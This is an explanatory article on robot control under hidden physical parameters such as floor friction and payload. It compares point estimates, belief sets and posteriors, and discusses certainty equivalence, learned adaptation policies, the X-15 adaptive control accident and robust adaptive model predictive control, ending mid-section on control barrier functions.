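# Belief over hidden physical conditions in robot control: caution, probing and usable uncertainty

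## What is hidden physical context, and what can a robot know about it?

A robot's sensors can usually measure its position and surroundings well. They can rarely measure the weight of a closed box, the grip of a floor, the stiffness of a cable or the wear in a joint, although any of these can determine whether an action is safe. Such quantities make up the robot's latent physical context, usually written θ. Research on control under hidden context studies how a controller should act when it has some evidence about θ but cannot measure it directly.

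A wheeled robot is driving straight at a wall 0.5 m away. It measures its distance and speed well but has no sensor for the friction coefficient μ, which is the largest friction force the floor can supply divided by the robot's weight. Its designers know only that μ is between 0.2 (a wet, polished floor, say) and 0.8 (dry rubber). If the robot brakes as hard as the floor allows, it slows at μg, where g is 9.81 m/s², and from speed v it stops after v²/(2μg). From 2 m/s, it stops in about 0.25 m if μ is 0.8 and 1.02 m if μ is 0.2. The sensor readings before braking are identical in the two cases. The highest speed from which the robot can still stop in half a metre is 2.8 m/s if μ is 0.8 and 1.4 m/s if μ is 0.2.

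### The model

The general form is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), θ, w(t)).

The state x is everything that matters for the task and changes from moment to moment. For the floor robot, this is its distance d from the wall and its speed v. The action u is what the controller chooses, here a commanded deceleration. The hidden parameter θ is μ. The disturbance w is everything else that affects the next state, such as a bump or jitter in the brakes. The function f, called the dynamics, gives the next state from x, u, θ and w. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) uses this model and adds a second equation for measurements that carry indirect evidence about θ.

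For the floor robot, with a time step Δt, the model can look like this:

d(t+1) = d(t) − v(t)Δt

v(t+1) = v(t) − min(u(t), μg)Δt + w(t)

Because of the "min", μ affects the motion only when the requested deceleration exceeds what the floor can supply. Below that limit, the robot gets the deceleration it requests. A robot that cruises or brakes gently can therefore collect a lot of data and learn almost nothing about the floor's friction except that it was enough for gentle braking. Identifiability is the question of whether the available observations can distinguish two values of θ.

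*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) treats a family of tasks as one model with a few unknown numbers, and its title has become the standard name for this idea. (A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of sequential choice, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The paper's examples are bats of different weights and lengths, cups with different amounts of liquid, and cars that handle differently. An agent that has swung several bats should not have to learn swinging from scratch when it picks up a new one. It needs to find only the few numbers that describe the new bat, and then it has an ordinary control problem.

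### What data can reduce, and what they cannot

Both θ and w make the outcome of an action uncertain, but they differ in how much the robot can learn about them from experience. The floor has the same μ each time the robot brakes on it, so every hard stop gives more evidence about μ. The disturbance takes a new value at every step, and if those values are independent, past ones don't help predict the next. After a hundred stops, the robot might know μ to two decimal places and still miss its stopping point by a centimetre because of bumps. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. More data reduce epistemic uncertainty, but the robot can only manage aleatoric uncertainty by leaving some spare distance and correcting errors as they appear.

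Whether a hidden condition counts as a disturbance, w, or a fixed parameter, θ, is partly up to the designer. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that spans control theory and reinforcement learning, that the bounded "disturbances" of classical design can include unknown dynamics as well as noise. If the designer treats friction as part of w, the controller keeps guarding against a wet floor even after a thousand stops on a dry one. The opposite mistake is to treat something that varies at random as part of θ. The controller's belief then narrows around a fixed value that doesn't exist. Enwerem and colleagues define their belief over a fixed unknown parameter, which they distinguish from an unobserved state, an additive disturbance and a model error that drifts over time.

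Doshi-Velez and Konidaris assume that θ stays constant throughout a task and that the agent knows when it has changed. This is reasonable for a bat, but less so for a floor, which can change during a task without the robot knowing. *Hidden Parameter Recurrent State Space Models For Changing Dynamics Scenarios* (2022) makes a weaker assumption, that gravity, friction or actuator strength stays constant over a short segment of the motion, and its model infers the value afresh from recent observations. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), Li, Ai and colleagues changed θ abruptly while a four-legged robot was walking, by putting 5 kg on its back or by cutting the joint ranges of one front leg to 0.3 of normal. Their estimator settled on the new values in about 0.4 s.

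That is quick, though a wheeled robot at 2 m/s would cover 0.8 m in the same time, and the wall in the example is only 0.5 m away. If θ is constant, every past measurement stays valid and the uncertainty can only shrink, but if θ can change, measurements become less reliable as they age. A careful controller then has to let its uncertainty grow whenever it has gone a while without new evidence.

### Three things a controller can hold about θ

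Suppose the floor robot brakes hard for an instant, its wheels slide, and it measures a deceleration of 4.9 m/s² with a sensor whose error is at most about 1 m/s². It can record what it has learned about μ in three ways.

The robot can keep a point estimate, 4.9/9.81, or about 0.5, which is a single value that the controller uses as if it were true. This takes little computation, and the value fits straight into the stopping formula. But a point estimate doesn't include how reliable it is. The controller would pick the same speed whether the 0.5 came from one noisy reading or a thousand readings, and with only one noisy reading, the robot could well hit the wall.

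The robot can keep a belief set, which contains every value that the data and the noise bound have not ruled out. With this reading, the set runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The true μ must lie in this set if the sensor respects its noise bound and the initial range of 0.2 to 0.8 was correct. The set doesn't indicate which values are more probable, so 0.41 counts as much as 0.5, and a controller that accounts for the whole set must prepare for the worst value in it, however implausible.

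The robot can instead keep a posterior, a probability distribution over μ that combines what the designers assumed beforehand (the prior) with how well each value explains the data. If the posterior is a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, there is a roughly 2% chance that μ is below 0.4. A controller can use such probabilities, for instance by limiting the average outcome over a stated worst fraction of cases, known as conditional value-at-risk or CVaR. However, a posterior rules nothing out for certain, and its probabilities are only as good as the prior and the noise model behind them. The data usually provide the least information about the tails, which matter most for safety.

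Enwerem and colleagues write the posterior as b(θ), the probability of θ given all states and measurements so far. For most realistic dynamics it has no closed form, so they approximate it with weighted guesses, called particles, and raise the weight of a guess when it predicts the next measurement well. The word "belief" covers both the set and the distribution. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025), whose examples of hidden parameters include terrain friction, treats some such belief as necessary for any agent that cannot observe θ. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris were more permissive, allowing either a policy based on a point estimate or planning over the whole belief.

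### Margins, replanning and filters

To act on what it knows about hidden conditions, a controller needs a way to measure safety. It usually uses a safety margin, a number that is positive while a constraint holds and negative once the robot violates it. Enwerem and colleagues define a trajectory's margin as the smallest value along it, so that a brief drop isn't averaged away.

For the floor robot, the obvious margin is the distance to the wall, which does not depend on μ. A better margin accounts for the robot's future motion. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the signed distance to failure and computes, for each state, the largest minimum distance that any sequence of actions could still achieve. For a robot heading straight at a wall, this is d − v²/(2μg). At half a metre from the wall and 2 m/s, the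 value is about +0.25 m on the best floor and −0.52 m on the worst, where braking cannot prevent a collision. Friction therefore affects safety well before any collision, because it limits what the robot can still do.

Many of the controllers that use such margins are forms of model predictive control, or MPC. Brunke and colleagues describe how it works. At every time step, the controller uses its model to find the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, subject to the constraints. It applies only the first action, measures the state again, and makes a new plan. The floor robot might plan one second ahead, ten times a second. Replanning corrects many small errors because each plan starts from the robot's newly measured state, but it does not correct a wrong μ. Unless the controller also updates its belief about θ, all ten plans made in that second use the same wrong value.

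A safety filter is a separate component between another controller and the motors. It passes proposed actions that it classifies as safe and changes the others. Wang and colleagues define it as having three parts: a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe (for the floor robot, full braking), a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a scheme for intervening. Some filters intervene only when the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, where they switch to the fallback. This restricts the robot least but can make it jerk back and forth at the boundary. Others solve a small optimisation problem at each step and apply the safe action closest to the proposed one, which gives a smoother correction.

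The basic theory in that tutorial assumes known, deterministic dynamics f(x, u), with no θ. A filter built on μ = 0.8 would therefore let the robot approach the wall at 2 m/s on any floor. *Physical AI* (2026), a broad survey, accordingly requires a filter to have, among other things, fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, corrective actions that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) accounts for θ by running the planned actions in a physics simulator under different values of the uncertain parameters. Checking every step of the plan against the full range of values would take too much computation, so the method checks only the transitions where failure looks most likely and gives a probabilistic bound on violations rather than a guarantee.

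### Named parameters and learned codes

So far θ has been a named physical quantity, such as μ or a payload in kilograms, that anyone with the right instrument could measure to check the robot's estimate. *Learning What Matters* (2026) restricts its hidden parameters to physical ones because people can interpret them and because they can go straight into a model that predicts motion. Many neural-network policies instead use a short list of numbers without units, which a network infers from recent motion. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) calls the first approach explicit identification and the second implicit identification.

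The best-known implicit system is *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), by Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021). They trained a four-legged robot in simulation under varying conditions, including friction from 0.05 to 4.5 and payloads from 0 to 6 kg. One network compressed 17 numbers describing the conditions into a code of 8, which the walking policy received as an input. A real robot has no access to the 17 numbers, so a second network learned to reproduce the code from the last half second of states and actions. Kumar and colleagues argue that the code need not be correct in any "ground truth" sense as long as it leads to the right action. That seems fair for walking but less adequate for safety, because the stopping formula needs μ and nobody can tell which of the 8 numbers, or what combination of them, to use in its place.

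A code can also stand for several physical situations. Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026) point out in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* that a heavy quadcopter and a lighter one with weaker motors can fly in exactly the same way. They trained a network to turn each code into a distribution over 19 physical parameters, and compared it with a network that produced a single best guess. On recorded data from a fast real flight, motor commands computed from the sampled parameters had a correlation of 0.72 with the policy's own commands, compared with 0.08 for the single guess. The test measures agreement between commands, so it doesn't show that the method recovers the true mass, but it suggests that one code covers a family of systems. The floor robot has the same problem. A deceleration of 3 m/s² could mean a slippery floor, or worn brakes on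 a floor with good grip. The difference matters a lot when the robot takes a corner, though hardly at all when it stops in a straight line.

Using named parameters may reduce a robot's performance only slightly. Li and colleagues built both versions around the same walking controller, and in simulation both performed nearly as well as a policy that received the true values. They chose the named version for the real robot because they could inspect its estimates. With a 5 kg load from the start, the named version succeeded in five of its ten trials, while the controller without adaptation succeeded in none. The comparison covers only one robot and two kinds of change, so it may not hold for contact with soft or breakable objects.

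The choice between a name and a code is separate from the choice between a point, a set and a distribution. The estimators of Li and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues are both trained to minimise squared error, and each outputs a single vector with no indication of how far off it might be.

### Robust and adaptive control

Control theory had two established ways to handle unknown parameters long before neural policies. Robust control sets a range of possible values in advance and uses one fixed controller that works for all of them. Adaptive control estimates the parameters during operation and adjusts the controller to the estimate. On the floor, a robust design always caps the speed at 1.4 m/s, while an adaptive design that has just estimated μ at 0.5 allows 2.2 m/s.

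Brunke and colleagues describe limits to both approaches. Robust designs mostly apply to linear systems with known error bounds. Adaptive designs need to know how the unknown parameter enters the dynamics, tend to overfit to the latest observations, and generally don't guarantee that the estimate will converge to the true value. A controller that keeps a belief can use elements of both, and in dual control it also chooses its actions partly for what they will reveal about θ. With the belief set from the braking test, the floor robot would start under the robust speed cap of 1.4 m/s and raise the cap to about 2.0 m/s once it had ruled out the values below 0.4.

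## Why is a single best estimate risky?

The simplest way to use an estimate of μ is to put it into the stopping formula and drive at the speed the formula gives. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. The controller takes the action that would be best if the estimate were exact. For one well-studied class of problems, no controller can do better, but the reasons for this all fail when there is a wall in front of the robot.

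### Where certainty equivalence is optimal

In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the cost is a sum of squares. The smallest case has a single number x that the robot wants to bring to zero, with x(t+1) = x + u + w, where the noise w averages zero. If r is the price of effort and E[·] stands for an average, the expected cost of one step is

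E[(x + u + w)² + ru²] = (x + u)² + ru² + E[w²].

The noise adds E[w²] to the expected cost, but that term does not depend on u, so the best action is −x/(1 + r) however large the noise. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) gives the argument for many dimensions and many steps. The expected future cost stays quadratic, so at every step the noise adds only a term that does not depend on the action, and the controller loses nothing by replacing w with its mean.

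All of this assumes known dynamics. Suppose instead that x(t+1) = x + bu + w, where b is how strongly the action works, and the controller knows only that b has mean b̄ and variance σ². The expected cost becomes

(x + b̄u)² + σ²u² + ru² + E[w²].

Now the uncertainty multiplies the action. The best u is −b̄x/(b̄² + σ² + r). Certainty equivalence uses the same formula without the σ². With b̄ = 1 and r = 0, the robot should apply only 80% of the certainty-equivalent correction when the standard deviation σ is 0.5, and half of it when σ is 1.

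Over several steps, actions can also change how much the controller later knows, which control theorists call the dual effect. The floor robot, for example, learns much about μ only by braking hard. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts the main theorem, by Bar-Shalom and Tse. It states that, for linear-quadratic problems, certainty equivalence holds if and only if actions do not affect the covariance (roughly, the spread) of later estimation errors. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in half of the proof and a counterexample in which certainty equivalence is optimal even though actions affect that spread. The exact boundary is still a research topic, as the title of *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) indicates.

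A suboptimal controller can still perform almost as well as the optimal one. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) considers a controller that fits a linear model to data and then treats it as the truth. The loss in performance grows with the square of the error in the model's parameters, so halving the error quarters the loss. The paper also shows that this controller performs better than earlier methods that explicitly allowed for model error. This is a serious argument for point estimates, and it works because a smooth loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum, so a slightly wrong action is only very slightly worse.

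A wall has no such flat region. If the floor robot drives at the highest speed that its estimate μ̂ permits, and the true μ is lower, it hits the wall at a fraction √(1 − μ/μ̂) of its original speed. If μ is 1% below μ̂, the robot hits the wall at a tenth of its original speed, and if μ is 4% below, at a fifth. The square root magnifies small errors, which squaring would make negligible. Hard constraints cause trouble even when θ is known exactly. If a robot knows μ and aims to stop right at the wall, but bumps are equally likely to lengthen or shorten the stop, it will hit the wall in half its runs.

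### Driving on the average floor

Suppose cleaners leave the floor wet one day in ten, so the robot gives 90% probability to a friction coefficient of μ = 0.8 and 10% to μ = 0.2. If it plans with the mean, 0.74, it can travel at up to 2.69 m/s when it is half a metre from a wall. At that speed it stops in 0.46 m on a dry floor, but it needs 1.85 m on a wet one, so it hits the wall at 2.3 m/s. To stop in time on either floor, it can travel at no more than 1.40 m/s.

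Using the mean has barely made the robot more careful. A one-in-ten chance of a serious collision has slowed it by only 0.11 m/s from the 2.80 m/s it would drive if it were certain the floor was dry. The mean minimizes expected squared error, which counts a guess that is 0.1 too high the same as one that is 0.1 too low and takes no account of the wall. But the robot crashes if it drives too fast, whereas driving too slowly only means it takes 7.1 s instead of 3.7 s to cover ten metres of corridor.

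Also, no floor in this example has μ = 0.74. The mean happens to be close to the dry value, so the robot behaves sensibly on dry days, but an average can be wrong in every case. If a walking robot is equally likely to have a heavy bag strapped to its left or right side, the average centre of mass is on the midline. A controller that uses this average will not make the robot lean, although it needs to lean to one side or the other.

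The robot could still hit the wall if it averaged the stopping distances instead of the friction values, although doing so makes some sense because distance depends on 1/μ. At 2.69 m/s the average stopping distance is 0.60 m, which is past the wall. Slowing to 2.46 m/s brings the average down to half a metre, but the robot still needs 1.54 m to stop on a wet floor. Using the most likely friction value is worse because it allows the full 2.80 m/s.

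The estimate also doesn't show how much data it is based on. If a thousand hard stops had shown the friction to be 0.74, driving at 2.69 m/s would be about right. A controller that receives only "0.74" cannot distinguish that case from this one, and it has no reason to tap the brakes to find out. In *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness*, Curtis, Matheos and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that a robot that treats its knowledge as complete may act confidently with catastrophic results, and will never have a reason to seek information.

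### Learned policies that receive one vector

Rapid Motor Adaptation, Kumar and colleagues' walking system with the 8-number code, applies certainty equivalence literally. On the real robot, the policy uses the estimated code exactly as it used the true code in training.

The system worked well in simulated tests, where the physical conditions ranged slightly beyond those in training and changed at random about once every hundred control steps. It succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 76.2% for a policy that received the true code and 62.4% for one that had no code but had trained over the same varied physics. Not knowing θ therefore lowered the success rate by about 14 percentage points, and estimating it recovered 11 of them. Most of the remaining failures also occurred when the policy had the true code, so a better representation of uncertainty might not have prevented them.

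In *LOAD*, Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026) tried a task with less room for error. A four-legged Unitree Go2 walks along a beam 8 or 10 cm wide, carrying an unknown number of one-kilogram sandbags in a basket on its back. On open ground, a robot that misjudges its load can put a foot out to the side, but the beam leaves little space for that.

LOAD feeds the recent history of joint and body motion to two recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. One outputs ten numbers describing how the torso's mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia differ from those of the unloaded robot. Ren and colleagues trained it in simulation to minimise squared error against the true values, using coordinates that ensure the outputs always describe a physically possible body. The other network outputs six numbers with no assigned meaning, which it learns through the walking policy's reward.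 The policy combines all sixteen numbers with terrain information to choose target joint positions. A "teacher" version receives a height map of the beam from the simulator, with some noise added, and a "student" then learns to imitate it using a depth camera.

In simulation, with an 8 kg load on one side, a teacher policy given neither the ten physical estimates nor the six-number code crossed an 8 cm beam in 41.7% of trials. Adding the estimates alone raised this to 62.0%, adding the code alone raised it to 91.7%, and adding both raised it to 95.3%. Averaged over 49 combinations of beam width and load, LOAD succeeded 96.5% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the same design with true inertial values. The estimates were not especially accurate. In a test with 6 kg on the left side, the estimate of the sideways shift in the centre of mass was right within about a second, but the mass and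 inertia estimates stayed too high throughout. Because the policy trained with these estimates as inputs, it may have learned to allow for their usual errors.

The advantage of the combined design was larger with the camera. On a 10 cm beam with 8 kg, the LOAD student succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with 70% using only the code and 12% using only the physical estimates. The real robot crossed a 10 cm beam with up to 6 kg on one side and a 15 cm beam with up to 9 kg, compared with 0 kg and 6 kg using only the code. These maximum loads don't show how often the robot would fall.

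Together, the two systems are a good argument for point estimates. The estimates take little computation. The Unitree A1 that Kumar and colleagues used has little computing power, yet it could update the code ten times a second and choose actions a hundred times a second. In both sets of simulations, replacing the estimate with the truth improved average success by less than three points. A belief-based controller has to compute more at each step, and it could improve these averages very little.

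But the averages depend on conditions resembling those in training. LOAD trained with loads of up to 8 kg. At 10 kg on the 8 cm beam, the teacher's success fell from 95.3% to 69.8%, and at 12 kg the student stayed below 50% on every beam tested. The inertial estimates became less accurate above 8 kg, but this only partly explains the decline, because a policy that received the true inertial values (without the six-number code) also declined at 10 to 12 kg. The estimator has no way to signal that a load is unfamiliar. It outputs ten numbers for 12 kg just as it does for 4 kg, and the policy uses them in the same way. A network can output a distribution over its code instead, but neither system does, and Ren and colleagues leave "uncertainty-aware conditioning" to future work.

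### The first moments after a change

A wrong point estimate may not stay wrong for long, and a policy trained over varied physics may cope until the estimate catches up. A test by Kumar and colleagues partly supports this. They wrapped a robot's feet in plastic and had it walk across an oil-covered plastic sheet, which it did successfully in 90% of runs. In the run they plot, the robot began to slip after about two seconds and its gait became irregular. Two components of the code then shifted, the gait recovered, and the code stayed at its new values while the floor remained slippery.

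The robot could adapt only after it slipped, because the slip was the evidence that the surface had changed. The estimator reads the last half second of motion and produces a new code every tenth of a second. For at least part of that tenth of a second, the robot is walking on oil while its policy still uses a code for a dry surface. A four-legged robot moving at about 0.35 m/s can tolerate this, since it covers less than 4 cm in that time and a slip does not always lead to a fall.

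Training over varied physics helps the robot survive the slip, but a policy trained to use an estimate of the physics may be less robust than one that learned to be careful everywhere without an estimate. When Kumar and colleagues switched off the adaptation module that supplies the estimate in simulation, success fell to 52.1%, ten points below the policy trained without one. The comparison isn't exact, since a missing estimator is a harsher test than one that lags by half a second.

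The floor robot is in a harder position because nothing slips while it cruises, which leaves even an excellent estimator with no evidence of a wet floor. Suppose the robot approaches at 2.69 m/s, brakes half a metre from the wall, and has the exact value of μ a tenth of a second later. By then it is 0.24 m from the wall and still moving at 2.50 m/s. It needs 1.59 m to stop, so it can't avoid the crash. Fast adaptation is enough only when the robot can survive its first mistake. Here, the controller has to allow for a wet floor before it has any evidence of one.

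Ren and colleagues have not yet tested loads that change during a walk, so LOAD's results do not establish how a beam-walking robot would cope with such a change.

### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller can also misinterpret evidence it already has. The best-documented case is the X-15, an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. On one of the three aircraft, an adaptive system adjusted the gain, which is how far the control surfaces move for a given error in the aircraft's rotation. The right gain depends on how strongly the surfaces act, which varies enormously with air density. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system set the gain without measuring the air. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then held the oscillation below a preset size.

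A lack of oscillation therefore counted as evidence that the surfaces were weak and the gain could go up. But the system could fail to detect oscillation for other reasons. During re-entry, slack in the mechanical linkages hid the growing strength of the surfaces, so the gain stayed at its maximum for too long. In two other incidents, large commands saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation the system monitored. The gain rose past the safe limit, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. NASA describes the gain changer in these incidents as "misled". The report still judges the system reliable over its 65 flights, and superior to the fixed-gain version for flights outside the atmosphere.

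The last of those flights, on 15 November 1967, killed the pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft later went into a spin and came out of it after three turns. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive system began to oscillate and drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later. Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to the loads from this oscillation, but also blame the untested equipment, a confusing cockpit display and a ground team that did not abort the flight.

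Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain the control failure differently. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, dived and spun much as the real one had, because the adaptive gains could not compensate for so large a change. However, the 80% figure is an assumption, and the simulation didn't reproduce the recovery from the spin. Their own modern adaptive controller completed the manoeuvre under the same fault, even though it also adjusts single values rather than keeping a belief. The accident is therefore good evidence that an adaptive controller can act on a wrong reading of its conditions, but weaker evidence that a controller with a belief was the only remedy.

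### Ruling out actions over the whole belief

TAMPURA, a planner built by Curtis and colleagues, combines short routines, such as picking up an object or moving to a point, into a longer task. Each routine receives the current belief rather than only the likeliest value, and this can change which actions it selects. In one example, a mobile robot has a distribution over its possible positions. Its "move to point X" routine selects only actions that would avoid a collision from every position with nonzero probability. It therefore sometimes rejects an action that looks safe and more efficient from the likeliest position.

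The planner above these routines also considers several possible outcomes. Many earlier planners assume one result for each action, which is certainty equivalence applied to whole plans. TAMPURA uses such simplified plans only to find promising sequences of routines. It then simulates those sequences many times to estimate the probability of each outcome, and plans again using those probabilities. If the description of "pick up" includes the possibility that a glass object breaks, the final plan can account for that risk. Curtis and colleagues report that, in simulated tasks that included uncertain friction or mass, TAMPURA significantly outperformed reinforcement learning and planners that assume a single outcome.

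Position is a changing state and μ is a fixed parameter, but the collision rule carries over directly. For the two possible floors, it gives 1.40 m/s. It would give the same speed if the chance of a wet floor were one in a million, because any possible value counts, however unlikely. The resulting speed also depends on how the robot stores its belief. A bell curve gives some probability to every value, including friction so low that no speed is safe. A set of sampled guesses, by contrast, gives no protection against a wet floor if none of the samples is wet.

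## How can a controller stay safe for every parameter value not yet ruled out?

A belief set avoids both problems with TAMPURA's collision rule, because it has definite ends and no gaps between them. In control theory, the standard way to compute a belief set is set-membership estimation, which needs an initial range that contains the true θ and a bound on the size of the disturbance or sensor error.

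### Ruling out values

The floor robot starts with μ between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose it brakes hard for a moment, its wheels slip, and it measures a deceleration of 6 m/s² with an error of at most 1 m/s². The true deceleration is between 5 and 7 m/s², and because the wheels slipped, it equals μg. Dividing by 9.81 m/s² puts μ in [0.51, 0.71]. That interval is inside the initial range, so it becomes the new belief set. The robot plans for the lowest value in the set, so its speed limit half a metre from the wall rises from 1.40 to 2.24 m/s. At these speeds, ten metres of corridor take 4.5 s instead of 7.1 s.

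If a second hard brake on the same floor gives the 4.9 m/s² of the earlier example, which allows μ from 0.40 to 0.60, only values from 0.51 to 0.60 agree with both readings. The speed limit stays at 2.24 m/s, because the second reading lowered the top of the interval and the wall makes only the bottom matter. (The top would matter to a robot pushing a tall box, which can tip over on a floor with too much grip.)

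The robot can learn about the floor's grip without slipping. If it requests 4 m/s², measures 4 and doesn't slip, the floor can supply at least 3 m/s². This puts μ above 0.31 and raises the speed limit to 1.73 m/s, but leaves the upper bound on μ unchanged.

The general procedure repeats at every time step. The controller takes the last state, the action and the new state, and works out which values of θ could have produced that transition with an allowed disturbance. Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli (2025), in *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems*, call these values the non-falsified set. If W contains all allowed disturbances, the set is

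Δ(t) = {θ : x(t) − f(x(t−1), u(t−1), θ) ∈ W},

where f gives the next state without the disturbance. The new belief set is the overlap of Δ(t) with the old one.

If θ is fixed and the assumed bounds are true, every Δ(t) contains the true value. The belief set is the intersection of these sets, so it never grows and always contains the true value. Neither statement holds if θ can change, so a controller that expects changes has to widen its set as the readings get older.

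Suppose a third hard brake gives 2.5 m/s². That reading allows μ from 0.15 to 0.36, which doesn't overlap with [0.51, 0.60], so the set of possible values is now empty. No single value of μ explains all the data, which means at least one assumption is false. The floor may have changed, the sensor error may have exceeded 1 m/s², or the brakes may be worn, which the model leaves out. The controller can't tell from the empty set which of these happened, and it has no value to plan for. Its designers need to choose a response in advance, such as going back to the initial range and slowing to 1.40 m/s, or stopping if they no longer trust that range either. The assumptions can also be wrong when the set isn't empty.

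### Two unknowns in a box

With more than one unknown, a single measurement usually constrains a combination of them. Petrenz and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated mass attached to a spring and a damper. The mass is 1, the stiffness k lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the damping c lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and an unknown push d of up to 0.2 acts on the mass. Its acceleration is u − cv − kx + d, where u is the control force, v the velocity and x the position, so each transition gives the sum cv + kx to within 0.2. On a graph of c against k, that rules out everything outside a slanted band.

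The mass starts at rest at x = 4. Because v is zero, the first transition gives a lot of information about the stiffness k and none about the damping c. In the simulation, where the true k is 0.5 and the mass gets a constant push of 0.1, this transition narrows the range for k from [0.5, 1.5] to about [0.50, 0.53].

As bands at different angles overlap, the remaining region becomes a polygon (a polytope, when there are more unknowns) with more and more sides. Storing it exactly could eventually take too much memory and computation, so many designs enclose it in a simpler shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid. Petrenz and colleagues use a cube. For each parameter, they solve two small optimisation problems to find the smallest and largest values consistent with the old cube and about the last ten transitions. The widest of these ranges sets the size of the new cube.

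A cube takes the same amount of storage after a thousand steps as after one, but it can waste a lot of information. Its sides are all equal, so the least certain parameter sets the width for all the others. With k and c rescaled to have equally wide initial ranges, the first transition in this example doesn't shrink the cube at all, because c is still completely unknown. The controller plans with the cube, so it can't use its nearly exact value of k until the range of c also narrows. By then the first transition may have dropped out of the ten that the controller keeps. A box with sides of different lengths would avoid this loss, but it would still include corners that the slanted bands had ruled out.

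### Planning with a tube

One way to use the set is robust adaptive model predictive control. At each step, the controller plans a trajectory using the θ at the centre of the set and surrounds it with a reachable tube, which contains every trajectory that could result from a θ in the set and an allowed disturbance. If the floor robot brakes fully from 2 m/s with μ between 0.2 and 0.8, its possible stopping points span about 75 cm. Narrowing the range of μ to between 0.51 and 0.71 reduces that span to 11 cm.

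Petrenz and colleagues give the tube a fixed shape and let only its size s vary along the plan:

s(k+1) = (ρ + ηL)s(k) + d̄ + w.

Here k counts planned steps, and η is half the width of the parameter cube. ρ is the fraction of an existing error that remains after one step of feedback, and L measures how much a wrong θ can weaken that feedback. d̄ is the largest effect of the disturbance. The last term, w, is the largest error a wrong θ could cause at the planned state and action, and is proportional to η.

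Near the target, where w disappears, the tube settles at a size of d̄/(1 − ρ − ηL). For example, if ρ = 0.7, L = 0.4 and d̄ = 0.1, the tube settles at 1.0 when η = 0.5 and at 0.5 when η = 0.25. When η = 0.75, the denominator is zero and the tube never stops growing. A robot that starts with too wide a range for θ may therefore have no plan that it can prove safe, however slowly it moves.

The tube changes the robot's actions through constraint tightening. If the real limit on states and actions is Fx + Gu ≤ 1, the planned trajectory has to satisfy

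Fx + Gu + κs ≤ 1,

where κ is a fixed number that converts the size of the tube into the units of the constraint. When the data shrink η, they shrink s as well, and the plan can run closer to the real limit. The plan also affects its own tube, because w is larger for some states and actions than for others. An error in stiffness matters a lot when the spring is stretched to 4 and hardly at all near zero. A plan that spends time where θ matters has to leave more room, so the optimisation tends to favour gentler plans while θ is uncertain.

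These controllers must also guarantee that a safe plan will still exist at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. Each new cube lies inside the old one, so a plan that was safe for the old cube is still safe for the new one. The plan must also end somewhere the robot can remain safe indefinitely. Petrenz and colleagues build this end region from the plans and tubes of earlier runs of the same task, and enlarge it after each run.

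They repeated the spring task 20 times, holding the disturbance constant so that the runs were comparable. An earlier robust adaptive controller needed to plan at least 22 steps ahead, and with 25 steps it reached a final cost of 159. The new controller reached 140 with 12 steps, and its computation took 3.6 s on average, compared with 11.9 s for the earlier one. After 20 runs, its cost was less than 4% above the 135 that a controller would have if it knew the true stiffness and damping and had to guard only against the disturbance.

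That is encouraging, but the shrinking set doesn't explain the improvement from 159 to 140, because both controllers shrank their sets from run to run. Only the new one learned its end region. The simulated controller acts every 0.1 s, so if the computation times are per plan, the code is far too slow for a real robot.

In *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019) designed the earlier controller to keep the amount of computation constant as data accumulate. In their example, one method of building the tube gave a final size of 0.75 and needed 18,173 optimisation variables, while another gave 0.83 with 266. A plain controller with no tube needed 14. Making the tube about 10% narrower thus took nearly 70 times as many variables, which explains why practical designs accept some unnecessary caution.

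### Keeping a reserve of safety margin

A safety filter can use the set without planning a whole trajectory. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, which is a safety margin h(x) together with a limit on how quickly it may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The margin h may fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero. The difficulty is that ḣ depends on θ.

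*Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor and Ames, 2019) extended the method to unknown parameters by adjusting a point estimate θ̂ while the system runs. The drawback is that the controller must act as if the margin were never allowed to fall. If the margin were the distance to a wall, the robot could never move closer to the wall.

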